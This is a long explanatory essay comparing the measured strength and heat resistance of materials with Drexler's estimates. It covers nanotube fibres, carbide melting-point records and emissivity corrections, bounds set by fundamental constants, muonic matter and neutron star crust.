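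Fibres large enough to handle are about ten times weaker. In *Continuous carbon nanotube fiber with an extremely high average specific strength* (2025), Niu, He and colleagues made fibre in kilometre lengths with an average strength of 4.10 N/tex. In *Large Improvement of the Mechanical Strength of Carbon Nanotube Films* (July 2026), Hu, Feng and colleagues reached 7.04 N/tex, or 8.05 GPa, with narrow strips of nanotube film. They washed the strips in acid, hung a 100-gram weight from them for half an hour to align the tubes, and heated them to about 1,000 °C with a three-second electric current. They tested only 10-millimetre lengths, so by Weibull's argument a kilometre-long strip would probably be weaker.

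Ordinary carbon fibre has improved too. Toray (2023), a Japanese manufacturer, announced its T1200 grade, with a strength of up to 8.0 GPa. Divided by its density, this is 4.4 N/tex, slightly better than the kilometre-long nanotube fibre. CGTN's *China develops ultra-strong, cutting-edge carbon fiber material* (2026) reported Chinese production of T1200-grade fibre at the hundred-ton level in March 2026, and Xinhua's *China's aerospace-grade super fiber goes industrial* (2026) reported large-scale production in June of a T1000-grade fibre stronger than 6.5 GPa.

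| Material | Length tested or made | Strength (GPa) | Strength by weight (N/tex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single nanotube, Bai and colleagues | 1.5 mm | 122 | 54 |
| Seven nanotubes, tension evened out, Bai and colleagues | 1.5 mm | 88 | 39 |
| Nanotube film strip, Hu and colleagues | 10 mm | 8.05 | 7.04 |
| Nanotube fibre, Niu and colleagues | kilometres | – | 4.10 |
| Carbon fibre T1200, Toray | continuous | 8.0 | 4.4 |
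| Best piano wire | continuous | 3.3 | 0.43 |

By weight, T1200 is thus about ten times as strong as piano wire, which on that reading matches Drexler's limit. The film strips are about sixteen times as strong as the wire.

The big drop in the table, between the bundle of seven and the film strip, comes mainly from slipping. Only weak forces hold neighbouring tubes together, so short tubes pull out of a fibre before they break. Bai and colleagues cite a friction of about 5 trillionths of a newton per nanometre for a tube lying on silica. If friction between tubes is similar, a tube that can bear 270 billionths of a newton needs about 54 micrometres of overlap for friction to load it fully. Some of the best-known spun fibres contain tubes that average only 5 or 12 micrometres in length. *A Meta‐Analysis of Conductive and Strong Carbon Nanotube Materials* also identifies slipping as the usual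 limit in well-aligned fibres.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues, in *Carbon nanotube fibers with dynamic strength up to 14 GPa* (2024), filled the gaps in a nanotube fibre with a strong polymer and rolled it flat. The fibre broke at 8.2 GPa when pulled slowly, but held 14 GPa when stretched so fast that it lengthened by 1% in seven millionths of a second. The tubes had too little time to slide, so more of them broke together.

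### How strong could a very long cable be?

In *On the Strength of the Carbon Nanotube-Based Space Elevator Cable* (2006), the engineer Pugno argued that a cable about 100,000 kilometres long would have at most about 30% of a nanotube's ideal strength. He reasoned that a cable of some $10^{23}$ tubes is statistically bound to contain defects. The smallest possible defect is one missing atom, which by his theory leaves a tube with 71% of its strength. A wider hole raises the stress at its edge a little over threefold, which leaves about 30%.

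His estimates for the whole cable were lower still, at 22 GPa and 15 GPa. The higher one comes from Weibull's formula with $m$ equal to 118, but the evidence for that value is weak. It comes from an experiment in which two layers of nanotube sheet held 40 thousandths of a newton and twelve layers held 235, when perfect proportion would have given 240. A measuring error of 2% could explain the whole shortfall. Pugno also estimated $m$ by comparing microscopic tubes with a metre-long cable. That gave 2.7, a value at which the formula predicts practically no strength for the long cable. The formula can therefore hardly settle how strong the cable would be.

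The estimate of 15 GPa is better supported. It comes from a computer simulation of a network of tubes that break one by one, and Daniels's formula gives 16 GPa from the same inputs. But both calculations use measurements from 2000 of tubes whose strength varied widely and was typically only 34 GPa. Zhu and colleagues report 118.9 ± 4.5 GPa for the 2018 tubes. If that margin describes the spread between tubes, a large bundle would lose only about an eighth of their strength. Better synthesis is therefore a good objection to Pugno's estimates, though nobody has made nearly enough of these tubes for a cable.

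Heat makes some defects unavoidable, which might seem to give Pugno's conclusion a firmer basis. The numbers suggest otherwise. Creating a common defect, in which carbon rings of five and seven atoms replace the normal six, takes about 4.4 eV. At 1,150 °C, a typical furnace temperature for growing nanotubes, the expected share of defective sites is roughly

$$e^{-4.4/0.123} \approx 3\times10^{-16}$$

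where 0.123 eV is the thermal energy at that temperature. A tube two nanometres wide would have one such defect every ten kilometres or so. A missing atom should cost more energy and be rarer. The whole cable would still contain trillions of defects, but nearly all of its tubes would have none, and their neighbours could carry the load past the few that did.

Real tubes have far more defects than this because they grow quickly and suffer damage in processing. Some defects can be repaired. Zhu and colleagues describe work in which iron catalyst particles mend defects as a tube grows, and Hu and colleagues attribute part of their strips' gain in strength to repair by the electric current. But too much heat does harm, and strips heated to 1,800 °C came out weaker than those heated to 1,000 °C. In space, oxygen atoms would also erode a cable and small meteoroids would punch holes in it, so its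 owners would have to keep replacing damaged strands.

### Strength and toughness

Toughness, the energy a material absorbs before it breaks, often falls as strength rises, because it usually depends on movement inside the material. In a metal, dislocations move near the tip of a crack, which blunts the crack and absorbs energy. Blocking the dislocations makes the metal stronger but leaves cracks sharper. Sliding between nanotubes works in much the same way. When Hu and colleagues aligned the nanotubes in their strips, the strength rose from 2.96 to 5.57 N/tex, but the stretch at breaking fell from 18% to 7%.

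The trade-off between strength and toughness has exceptions. Zhang and colleagues raised the strength of their fibre from 1.8 to 8.2 GPa and doubled its toughness to 170 million joules per cubic metre. Li, Huang and colleagues, in *Mechanically robust carbon nanotube composite fibers via reinforced intertube interactions* (2026), used a similar polymer to make a fibre with a strength of 3.52 GPa that was 2.7 times as tough as one without the polymer. Both groups strengthened the grip between tubes without locking them together completely.

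A flawless nanotube would absorb about 8 billion joules per cubic metre before breaking, far more than any of these fibres. But it stores much of that energy like a spring and releases it all at once when it breaks. Griffith saw this happen in silica rods that he had drawn thin in the middle. When the thin part broke, the thick ends often shattered too, although the load had not bent them. A structure stressed close to the ideal strength therefore needs barriers to keep damage from spreading, and these add weight and take up space.

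### Manufacture and physics

Manufacturing flaws cause nearly all of the tenfold loss of strength in nanotube fibres. These flaws are stray defects, uneven tension, poor alignment and short tubes, and no known physical law prevents makers from reducing any of them. The forces between tubes, however, are inherently weak. Longer tubes would compensate for this, as would chemical links between short ones, but each link weakens a tube by disturbing its wall. *A Meta‐Analysis of Conductive and Strong Carbon Nanotube Materials* cites a calculated maximum of 60 GPa for a fibre with the best possible linking, about half the strength of a single tube.

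In metals, physics accounts for more of the gap between real and ideal strength. The bonding that makes a metal easy to shape also lets dislocations move, and a large piece cannot stay free of them in ordinary use. Steelmakers can add obstacles to slow the dislocations, but a steel cable close to the ideal strength is much less likely than a carbon one.

A long carbon cable made with much better tubes than today's would probably have a strength between Pugno's 15 GPa and the 60 GPa of the linked fibre. Drexler's 33 GPa falls inside this range, so it may be a fair estimate for a practical cable.

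## What sets the highest temperature a solid can survive

Flaws that make a material ten times weaker usually have little effect on its melting temperature. A crack can start at a single weak spot, whereas melting involves the whole crystal.

### Energy against disorder

Atoms in a crystal usually have less energy than the same atoms in a liquid, because they are better bonded. The liquid has more entropy, which measures how many ways the atoms can arrange themselves and move. At a fixed temperature and pressure, a substance settles into the form with the lower free energy,

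$$G = H - TS$$

where $H$ is essentially the energy, $T$ the temperature in kelvin and $S$ the entropy. Since $T$ multiplies $S$, disorder counts for more as the temperature rises. The solid melts where the two forms have equal free energy, which happens at

$$T_m = \frac{\Delta H}{\Delta S}$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the heat of fusion, the energy needed to melt the solid, and $\Delta S$ is the entropy of fusion, the entropy the atoms gain by melting. A crystal can stay solid above this temperature for a moment if it is heated fast enough, as experimenters have seen in gold, but it is no longer stable.

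Tungsten melts at 3,695 K, the highest melting point of any metal. Hong and van de Walle (2015) give its heat of fusion as 0.37 eV per atom in *Prediction of the material with highest known melting point*. Dividing this heat by the melting temperature gives an entropy of fusion of about 1.16$k$ per atom, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. So each atom has about three times as many states available to it in the liquid as in the solid.

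Pulling a tungsten crystal apart into separate atoms takes about 8.9 eV per atom. Dividing that by Boltzmann's constant $k$ gives 103,000 K, the temperature expected from the bond energy alone. Tungsten melts at 3.6% of this temperature, mainly because melting leaves most of the bonding intact. Atoms in the liquid still have close neighbours on all sides, so the heat of fusion is only about 4% of the total bond energy.

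An older rule of thumb, which goes back to the physicist Frederick Lindemann in 1910, looks only at the solid. In its modern form, a crystal melts when its atoms vibrate by about a tenth of the distance between neighbours. If each atom behaves like a weight on springs of stiffness $\kappa$, the typical size of its vibration $u$ follows from $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa u^2 = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$. Setting $u$ equal to a fraction $c$ of the spacing $a$ gives

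$$T_m = \frac{\kappa\,c^2a^2}{3k}$$

The rule explains why stiffly bonded solids tend to melt at high temperatures. But it is rough, because $c$ varies between materials and the formula squares it. Raising $c$ from 0.10 to 0.12 raises the predicted temperature by 44%.

Lindemann's rule can also wrongly predict whether a change to a material will raise or lower its melting point. Removing some of the carbon atoms from hafnium carbide leaves the others more room to move, so by Lindemann's reasoning the melting point should fall, but in experiments it rises. Hong and van de Walle attribute this to the rule's neglect of the liquid, since the melting point depends on the energy and entropy of both the solid and the liquid.

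### Why carbides come out on top

The compounds with the highest known melting points are carbides of hafnium and tantalum, and closely related compounds that contain nitrogen. They have the structure of table salt, with metal and carbon atoms alternating in a cubic grid. In hafnium carbide, each atom bonds with its second-nearest neighbours as well as its nearest, and Hong and van de Walle calculated a heat of fusion of 0.81 eV per atom, more than twice tungsten's.

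Hafnium carbide melts at about 4,230 K. It would melt at about 8,100 K if it had tungsten's entropy of fusion, but its entropy of fusion is also nearly twice as large, at roughly 2.2$k$ per atom. A carbon atom's nearest neighbours in the crystal are all hafnium, but in the liquid carbon can also sit next to carbon and hafnium next to hafnium, which allows many more arrangements.

Hong and van de Walle identified several ways to push the melting temperature up a little:

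- Leaving some carbon sites empty adds disorder to the solid. If 18% of them are empty at random, the crystal gains about 0.26$k$ of entropy per atom, which narrows the liquid's advantage.
- Mixing hafnium with tantalum, which has one more outer electron, adjusts the number of electrons. Ideally they fill all the states that strengthen the bonds and none of those that weaken them.
- Replacing some carbon with nitrogen makes the liquid less favourable. Forcing two nitrogen atoms together inside the crystal costs 5.8 eV, compared with 3.6 eV for two carbon atoms, so nitrogen in the liquid mostly stays next to hafnium and fewer arrangements are available.

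A compound of hafnium, carbon and nitrogen was predicted to melt at a temperature up to 200 degrees higher than the known carbides, or about 5%. This fits Drexler's view that clever arrangements of atoms cannot greatly improve heat resistance. It fits less well with his guess that the best arrangements are regular, since the best refractory crystals seem to need a simple grid with atoms missing and mixed at random.

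### The record since 1930

In 1930 the German researchers Agte and Alterthum passed a current through carbide samples, each with a small hole, and watched for liquid to fill the hole. They measured melting points of 4,160 K for hafnium carbide and 4,215 K for a mixture with four parts tantalum to one part hafnium. Many textbooks later gave the second value as 4,215 °C, which is 273 degrees too high. *The highest melting point material* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) traced the error to a mix-up of units.

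By 1965 interest in rockets had prompted new measurements, and Rudy found melting points of 4,256 K for tantalum carbide and 4,201 K for hafnium carbide. *Carbides and Nitrides of Zirconium and Hafnium* explains that hafnium is hard to separate from zirconium, and that early samples often contained several per cent zirconium by weight. Zirconium carbide melts about 400 degrees lower than hafnium carbide, so Rudy later raised his value for hafnium carbide to 4,223 K to allow for the impurity. In 1967 another group again ranked the mixed carbide highest, at 4,263 K. The three groups disagreed about which material had the highest melting point, but their highest values were within 50 degrees of each other.

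Almost fifty years later, a team led from Imperial College London tried again with a laser (Cedillos-Barraza, Manara and colleagues, 2016, *Investigating the highest melting temperature materials*). They used graphite screws to hold small carbide discs in argon at about three times atmospheric pressure, which slowed evaporation. Laser pulses of between a tenth of a second and a second melted the middle of each disc, so the solid around it served as a crucible and kept out impurities. A weaker blue laser shone on the spot, and its reflection began to flicker when the surface melted. After each pulse the temperature fell, then held steady while the liquid froze. The team took this steady temperature as the melting temperature.

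The team measured melting points of 4,041 K (3,768 °C) for tantalum carbide, 4,178 K (3,905 °C) for the mixed carbide and 4,232 K (3,958 °C) for hafnium carbide. Imperial's announcement, *New record set for world's most heat resistant material* (Brogan), reported that both pure carbides had exceeded earlier measurements. This is true of hafnium carbide, but the result for tantalum carbide was lower than in all three older experiments. Hafnium carbide took the record only because the team's lower figure for tantalum carbide replaced Rudy's 4,256 K.

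### How emissivity changes the answer

At these temperatures, experimenters have to work out a sample's temperature from the light it gives off. A hotter surface glows more brightly, but its brightness also depends on the material. A black body, an ideal surface that absorbs all light, glows as brightly as any surface can at a given temperature. A real surface's emissivity, $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of that brightness it reaches.

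Suppose an instrument treats the sample as a black body and reads a temperature $T_r$. To a good approximation, the true temperature $T$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_r} + \frac{\lambda}{C}\ln\varepsilon$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $C$ is 14,388 micrometre-kelvins. Since $\varepsilon$ is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the sample is hotter than it looks.

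Cedillos-Barraza's team measured red light at 0.655 micrometres and took tantalum carbide's emissivity to be 0.52. Their result implies that the freezing surface was as bright at that wavelength as a black body at about 3,610 K, so correcting for emissivity raised the temperature by about 430 K.

*Melting of ultra-high temperature materials*, an April 2026 study from the European Commission's research service, used an emissivity of 0.24 instead and put tantalum carbide's melting point at 4,520 ± 73 K (4,247 °C). The same emissivity applied to the 2016 reading gives about 4,700 K, so the choice of emissivity is more than enough to explain the rise of nearly 480 degrees in the material's reported melting point.

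The margin of error published in 2016 was only 77 degrees. A small error in emissivity produces an error in temperature of

$$\frac{\delta T}{T} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{C}\,\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

so an error of 10%, which is what the team allowed for, shifts the result by about 74 degrees. Nearly the whole margin therefore came from this one assumption, and it could not cover an emissivity less than half as large.

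There were good reasons to doubt the emissivity value of 0.52. It came from measurements published in 1964 on solid samples no hotter than about 3,075 K, nearly a thousand degrees below the melting point. Emissivity also depends on carbon content and surface condition, and a molten surface is smoother and more mirror-like than a machined one. The team checked the old values against the colours of light from their own samples, but described this check as purely qualitative.

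The 2026 value looks too high, though. In *Recent advances in study of high-temperature behavior*, Sheindlin, Falyahov and colleagues determined the emissivity during the melting experiment. They found that tantalum carbide melts at 4,277 ± 12 K, over 150 degrees above the 2016 value, and hafnium carbide at 4,250 ± 20 K, close to its 2016 value. Rudy's older method also largely avoids the emissivity problem, because light bounces so many times inside a small hole that the hole glows almost like a black body. His value for tantalum carbide, 4,256 K, is 21 degrees below Sheindlin's. An emissivity of about 0.39 would bring the 2016 reading close to both.

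For now, the best-supported melting point for tantalum carbide is about 4,270 K. If the lower emissivity is right, someone will need to remeasure hafnium carbide in the same way before anyone can tell which of the two has the higher melting point.

### Hafnium carbonitride

In 2020 a group at the Russian university NUST MISIS made hafnium carbonitride, the kind of compound that Hong and van de Walle had predicted. They ignited a mixture of hafnium and carbon powder in nitrogen, then pressed and heated the product into a dense ceramic. They placed samples of it and hafnium carbide on a dumbbell-shaped graphite plate and ran a current through the plate, which got hottest where it was narrowest (Valeur, 2020, *Hot stuff*). At the hottest point the hafnium carbide melted and spread out, while the carbonitride only shrank a little as its grains packed together.

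In *Scientists develop the most heat-resistant material ever created* (2020), the university put the melting point above 4,000 °C but acknowledged that the group could not measure it exactly. The comparison with hafnium carbide also has a weakness, because the carbide can start to melt at about 3,450 K (3,180 °C) where it touches graphite. A mixture of two solids often melts at a lower temperature than either alone. If the carbide melted early for this reason, the test shows only that the carbonitride survived about 3,450 K.

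This objection comes from *A Study of the Properties of the Ultra-Refractory Ceramic HfC0.51N0.32* (2024), a paper in Russian by Onufriev, Savvatimskiy and colleagues. The team, which includes members of the 2020 group, clamped plates of the carbonitride a tenth of a millimetre thick between pieces of quartz glass and melted them within millionths of a second with a current of up to 33,000 amperes. Melting began at 3,700 ± 140 K and ended at 4,500 ± 200 K. The upper figure would be a record, but a part starts to lose its shape at the lower one, about 300 degrees below the temperature at which hafnium carbide began to melt in similar experiments.

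These results are uncertain too. Nobody had measured the carbonitride's emissivity, so the researchers estimated it at 0.7 from related materials. The samples also contained specks of hafnium oxide, iron and chromium, which melt at lower temperatures and may have made it harder to tell when the carbonitride began to melt.

Simulations agree that nitrogen raises the melting point, but their predicted temperatures differ. Wang and colleagues used a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms, which let them simulate far more atoms than the 64 that Hong and van de Walle could manage. In their simulations, the best compound melted at 4,236 K, about 80 degrees above the best hafnium carbide. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the melting point record to 4431 K*, searched the same combinations of hafnium, tantalum, carbon and nitrogen and found a maximum of 4,431 K, in a compound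 with very little tantalum. Most of the gap probably comes from the different approximations to quantum mechanics behind the two models. When Hong and van de Walle switched to a more accurate approximation for some of their compounds, the melting temperatures rose by 460 degrees on average.

### Drexler's 4,000 °C

The table gives the highest values from the main studies, for comparison with Drexler's estimate of 4,273 K.

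| Year | Material | Melting temperature (K) | In °C | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Tantalum-hafnium carbide | 4,215 | 3,942 | Liquid filling a hole |
| 1965 | Tantalum carbide | 4,256 ± 15 | 3,983 | Liquid filling a hole |
| 2016 | Hafnium carbide | 4,232 ± 84 | 3,958 | Laser, emissivity from older data |
| 2018 | Tantalum carbide | 4,277 ± 12 | 4,004 | Laser, emissivity measured |
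| 2025 | Hafnium-tantalum carbonitride | 4,431 | 4,158 | Simulation |
| 2026 | Tantalum carbide | 4,520 ± 73 | 4,247 | Laser, emissivity of 0.24 |

The best-supported record is within a few degrees of his figure, and even the highest value is only 6% above it. His estimate for strength was much less accurate, too low by a factor of three or more. The temperature limit was easier to estimate because the measured record had stood just below 4,000 °C since the 1960s, and flaws had not hidden the true limit as they had for strength.

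The record is only a lower bound on the highest possible melting point, and the simulated maximum applies to one family of compounds. But a solid with a much higher melting point would need a very large heat of fusion. A solid with hafnium carbide's entropy of fusion would need a heat of fusion of about 1.15 eV per atom to melt at 6,000 K, over 40% more than hafnium carbide's already exceptional value.

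Drexler limited his estimate to ordinary pressures, and this condition matters. Most solids expand when they melt, so squeezing them favours the solid. The melting temperature rises with pressure $P$ at the rate

$$\frac{dT_m}{dP} = \frac{T_m\,\Delta V}{\Delta H}$$

where $\Delta V$ is the increase in volume on melting. If hafnium carbide expands by 5 to 10%, each gigapascal raises its melting temperature by 20 to 40 degrees. One gigapascal is about ten thousand atmospheres, so this is little help to someone building a furnace. At extreme pressures the effect is large, and experimenters have melted diamond at about 9,000 K under a pressure of millions of atmospheres.

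Graphite needs much less pressure to survive higher temperatures. At atmospheric pressure it turns straight to vapour at about 3,900 K, but above roughly 120 atmospheres it stays solid until it melts at 4,900 to 5,000 K. At that pressure, graphite withstands higher temperatures than any carbide in the table.

### Why the useful temperature is lower

The edge of a spaceplane's wing can reach 4,000 °C during re-entry, according to Dmitry Moskovskikh, who heads the NUST MISIS centre that made the carbonitride. No known solid could be used there for long without protection, because solids can fail in several ways well below their melting temperature.

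Creep is the slow stretching of a hot solid under a steady load, as atoms hop from place to place. It usually becomes a concern above about 40% of the melting temperature in kelvin, which is 1,700 K for hafnium carbide. Its rate is roughly proportional to $e^{-Q/kT}$, where $Q$ is the energy barrier to a hop. With a barrier of 5 eV, warming a part from 2,300 to 2,400 K makes it stretch nearly three times as fast. Carbides are brittle when cold but begin to deform at about 1,100 K, only a quarter of their melting temperature. Sapphire softens much closer to its melting point, at 2,070 K compared with 2,310 K, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*.

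Oxidation is often a bigger problem. Hot hafnium carbide reacts with air to form hafnium oxide and carbon monoxide. The oxide can protect the carbide beneath it, but it melts at about 2,800 °C, more than 1,100 degrees lower than the carbide does, and escaping gas can break it open. Cedillos-Barraza told the American Ceramic Society that the main challenge in using these materials was improving their resistance to oxidation. Adding nitrogen may help with this too, since Wang and colleagues expect carbonitrides to release less gas as they oxidise.

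Hot solids evaporate even when air is kept out. The tungsten filament of an ordinary light bulb runs at about 2,800 K, three quarters of its melting temperature, and typically lasts around a thousand hours before it has evaporated enough to break. Carbides also lose carbon faster than they lose metal, so their composition changes as they heat up.

Rapid changes of temperature can crack a part even if it never gets hot enough to melt. When the surface cools faster than the interior, it tries to shrink and cannot, which puts it under a stress of about

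$$\sigma = \frac{E\alpha\,\Delta T}{1-\nu}$$

where $\alpha$ is the expansion per degree and $\Delta T$ the difference in temperature. For hafnium carbide, with a stiffness $E$ of 440 GPa, $\alpha$ of about 6 millionths and $\nu$ of 0.2, a difference of 100 degrees produces about 0.33 GPa, roughly enough to break a good ceramic. Cedillos-Barraza's team never let their discs cool below 1,500 K between pulses, partly to avoid this. Even so, cracks ran from the molten spot to the edge of the mixed carbide, and pieces fell off the hafnium carbide, which was about 15% pores.

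## Bounds from the constants of nature, and matter not made of ordinary atoms

Carbon and the carbides hold the records because their bonds are unusually strong, and someone may still find stronger ones. Three constants largely determine how strong a chemical bond can be: the electron's mass, its charge, and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects.

### The scale of a bond

A hydrogen atom is a single electron held by a proton. Electric attraction draws the electron inwards, but a particle in a smaller space has more energy of motion, by the rules of quantum mechanics. For an electron within a distance $r$ of the proton, the total energy is roughly

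$$E(r) = \frac{\hbar^2}{2m_e r^2} - \frac{e^2}{4\pi\epsilon_0 r}$$

Here $m_e$ and $e$ are the electron's mass and charge, $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $\epsilon_0$ is a fixed constant of electricity. The first term is larger at short distances and the second at long ones. The energy is lowest in between, at the Bohr radius, and removing the electron from there takes the Rydberg energy:

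$$a_B = \frac{4\pi\epsilon_0\hbar^2}{m_e e^2} \approx 0.053\ \text{nm} \qquad E_R = \frac{m_e e^4}{32\pi^2\epsilon_0^2\hbar^2} \approx 13.6\ \text{eV}$$

Bonds form when the outer electrons of neighbouring atoms rearrange under the same two influences. Bond energies are therefore a fraction of 13.6 eV, and bond lengths are a few Bohr radii. The strongest known bond in a neutral molecule is the one in carbon monoxide, which takes about 11 eV to break. The shortest, between two hydrogen atoms, is 1.4 Bohr radii long.

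### Stiffness, force and sound

A solid's bulk modulus depends on how sharply its energy rises when its volume changes. This gives $K = fE_b/a^3$, the formula from the first section with a numerical factor $f$ restored. *Speed of sound from fundamental physical constants* (Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues, 2020) reports that $f$ is between 1 and 4 for most strongly bonded solids. Trachenko sets $f$ to 1 and uses hydrogen's energy and length for $E_b$ and $a$, so his bound is $E_R/a_B^3$, the 14,700 GPa (147 megabar) given earlier.

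For a sheet one atom thick, the matching quantity is energy per unit area, $E_R/a_B^2$, which is about 780 newtons per metre. For a single chain of atoms, it is energy per unit length, $E_R/a_B$, which is a force of about 41 nanonewtons.

The speed of sound in a solid is $\sqrt{M/\rho}$, where $M$ is the stiffness against squeezing along one direction and $\rho$ the density. $M$ is again roughly $E_b/a^3$, and the density is the mass of an atom, $m$, divided by $a^3$. The spacing cancels, which leaves

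$$v \approx \sqrt{\frac{E_b}{m}}$$

Sound therefore travels fastest through light atoms with strong bonds. Hydrogen is the lightest atom, with almost exactly the mass of a proton, $m_p$, so the bound is

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{E_R}{m_p}} = \alpha c\sqrt{\frac{m_e}{2m_p}} \approx 36\ \text{km/s}$$

where $\alpha$, about 1/137, measures the strength of electric forces. A related argument, in *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (2024), limits superconductivity to temperatures of the order of 100 to 1,000 K.

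| Property | Bound | Best known material | Bound divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness of a solid | 14,700 GPa | Diamond, about 450 GPa | 33 |
| Stiffness of a sheet | 780 N/m | Graphene, 340 N/m | 2.3 |
| Force on a chain | 41 nN | Carbyne, 8–12 nN | 3.4–5.1 |
| Speed of sound | 36 km/s | Diamond, about 18 km/s | 2 |

The formula for the speed of sound has the most evidence. If all bonds had the same energy, the speed would be 36 km/s divided by the square root of the atomic mass $A$, in proton masses. Trachenko and colleagues compared this formula with measurements of 36 solid elements, from lithium to uranium. The calculated speed was between 0.6 and 2.4 times the measured one. When they fitted a curve of the predicted shape to the data and extended it to $A = 1$, it gave 37.35 km/s, 3% above the bound. In a wider set of 133 solids and liquids, sound was always slower than the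 bound.

Measured strengths of carbon chains can look higher than the table suggests. *Atomic structure and mechanical properties of carbyne* (2015) mentions tests in strong electric fields that found strengths above 270 GPa. But a chain that breaks at 12 nanonewtons has that strength only if its thickness is 0.24 nanometres or less, and chains in a cable probably could not pack that closely.

### How firm the bounds are

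These bounds are estimates rather than theorems, because each derivation leaves out a numerical factor that can matter. Diamond has 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, each with about 7 eV of bonding energy, which gives a bonding energy density of about 200 GPa. Its measured stiffness is more than twice that. A solid with hydrogen's length and energy scales would have a stiffness of about 59,000 GPa instead of 14,700 GPa if its factor were 4, the largest usual value.

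The problem is worse for chains. Trachenko presents 41 nanonewtons as a limit on the one-dimensional counterpart of stiffness, but compares it with the forces at which carbyne breaks, which are much smaller than carbyne's stiffness. Liu and colleagues found carbyne about twice as stiff as the stiffest known materials. If that means twice graphene's stiffness for the same weight, the stiffness of one chain is about 140 nanonewtons, more than three times Trachenko's proposed limit.

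The discrepancy is geometric, because a solid that shrinks by 1% in every direction loses about 3% of its volume. Stiffness depends on the square of the change, so the factor $f$ is nine times larger when the formula uses length instead of volume. A factor of 1 to 4 for solids becomes 9 to 36 for chains, and carbyne falls within that range. The 41 nanonewtons make more sense as a limit on breaking force. Carbyne's calculated breaking force, 11.7 nanonewtons, is only about 1.3 times its own bond energy divided by its bond length.

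The bound on sound has a similar weakness. With the stiffness just estimated, sound would travel along a carbyne chain at about 30 km/s, nearly three times the speed the formula gives for carbon and not far below the bound of 36 km/s. An element a third lighter than carbon with equally stiff bonds would exceed the bound. The only elements that light are hydrogen, helium and lithium, and none of them forms such chains.

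All the bounds also assume ordinary pressure. Trachenko and colleagues calculated that the speed of sound in a solid of single hydrogen atoms, the material their bound describes, passes 36 km/s at about 600 GPa. This solid would not survive at ordinary pressure, because its atoms would pair up into molecules.

A flawless crystal fails at a stress of very roughly a tenth of its stiffness, so Trachenko's figure suggests a maximum strength of about 1,500 GPa, or 6,000 GPa with the larger factor. This would rule out an ordinary solid a hundred times as strong as graphene, but not one ten times as strong. The argument against the latter is that chemists know all the light elements, and none forms better bonds than carbon.

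### Heavier particles in place of electrons

The same formulas also show what it would take to do much better. The Bohr radius is inversely proportional to the mass of the orbiting particle, and the Rydberg energy is directly proportional to it. Replacing electrons with heavier particles of the same charge would therefore make bonds both stronger and shorter:

$$E \propto m \qquad a \propto \frac{1}{m} \qquad \frac{E}{a^3} \propto m^4$$

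Strength per unit area would grow with the fourth power of the mass. Density would grow with the third power, because the same nuclei would sit closer together, so strength per unit weight would grow only in proportion to the mass. Melting temperature would also grow in proportion to the mass, because it scales with bond energy.

The muon is such a particle, with the electron's charge and 207 times its mass. If muons replaced all the electrons in a diamond, breaking a bond would take about 770 eV instead of 3.7 eV. The crystal would be nearly two billion times as strong as ordinary diamond, and a cubic centimetre would weigh 31 tonnes. By the same scaling, a muonic version of the most heat-resistant carbide would melt at nearly 900,000 K.

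But muons decay after about 2.2 millionths of a second (*Comprehensive study of muon-catalyzed nuclear reaction processes in the dtμ molecule*, 2021). They are also scarce. *The muon collider* (2026) puts the most intense beams of negative muons at 20 to 40 million per second. At that rate, fewer than a hundred exist at any moment, enough to replace the electrons in about fifteen carbon atoms.

Fusion is another problem for light muonic atoms. Physicists use muons to bind deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into very small molecules. *Muon-Catalyzed Nuclear Fusion* (2026) gives the distance between the nuclei as 280 femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), compared with 74,000 in an ordinary hydrogen molecule. *The muon collider* puts it at about 500. At either distance the nuclei fuse almost at once, so a solid made this way would explode. Carbon nuclei repel each other far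 more strongly and would fuse much more slowly, but the muons would still decay.

A muon can decay because there is a lighter charged particle, the electron, for it to turn into. The electron is stable because charge is conserved and no lighter particle has charge. A heavy substitute for the electron would need some other conserved property to keep it from decaying, and physicists know of no such particle.

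### Matter under a star's pressure

Neutron stars are the collapsed cores of large stars. In their outer kilometre, pressure has stripped the electrons from the atoms, leaving bare nuclei in a regular lattice among free electrons. The nuclei only repel one another, and each rests where the pushes from its neighbours balance. Shearing the lattice upsets this balance, which takes a stress proportional to

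$$\frac{n(Ze)^2}{a}$$

where $n$ is the number of nuclei per unit of volume, $Ze$ the charge of each, and $a$ roughly the distance between them.

Caplan, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity of Neutron Star Crusts*, simulated up to 960,000 nuclei. A flawless crystal withstood a stress of about 0.012 in the units above and broke at a shear of 11%. A solid made of many crystal grains gave way at a shear of 5% and then flowed steadily at a stress of about 0.002.

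In *The Breaking Strain of Neutron Star Crust and Gravitational Waves*, Horowitz and Kadau (2009) modelled the crust at a density of ten million tonnes per cubic centimetre. At that density, the 2026 results give strengths of about 2 × 10²⁷ Pa for the many-grained solid and 1.2 × 10²⁸ Pa for the flawless crystal. Horowitz and Kadau describe the crust as about ten billion times as strong as metal alloys, but these strengths are more than a billion billion times those of alloys. Per unit weight, the crust is only about 3,000 to 20,000 times as strong as graphene.

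The older simulations had found that even a neutron star crust made of many crystal grains would not break until it was sheared by about 10%. Caplan and Bransgrove (2026), in *Revisiting the Rheology of Neutron Star Crusts with Molecular Dynamics*, argued that those simulations had deformed the crystal too fast to give reliable results. In the slower simulations, the crust broke at a shear of about 5%.

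Pressure also protects the crust from the flaws that weaken ordinary solids. When Horowitz and Kadau put a hole two and a half spacings wide into a simulated crystal, the hole quickly closed, and the greatest stress the crystal could bear fell by only a quarter.

Without the pressure, however, the crust would not hold together. At the density above, its electrons alone exert an outward pressure of about 7 × 10³⁰ Pa, more than 500 times the stress that the flawless crystal can bear. Using a piece of crust outside the star would require a container that could withstand this outward pressure, made of a material far stronger than the crust.

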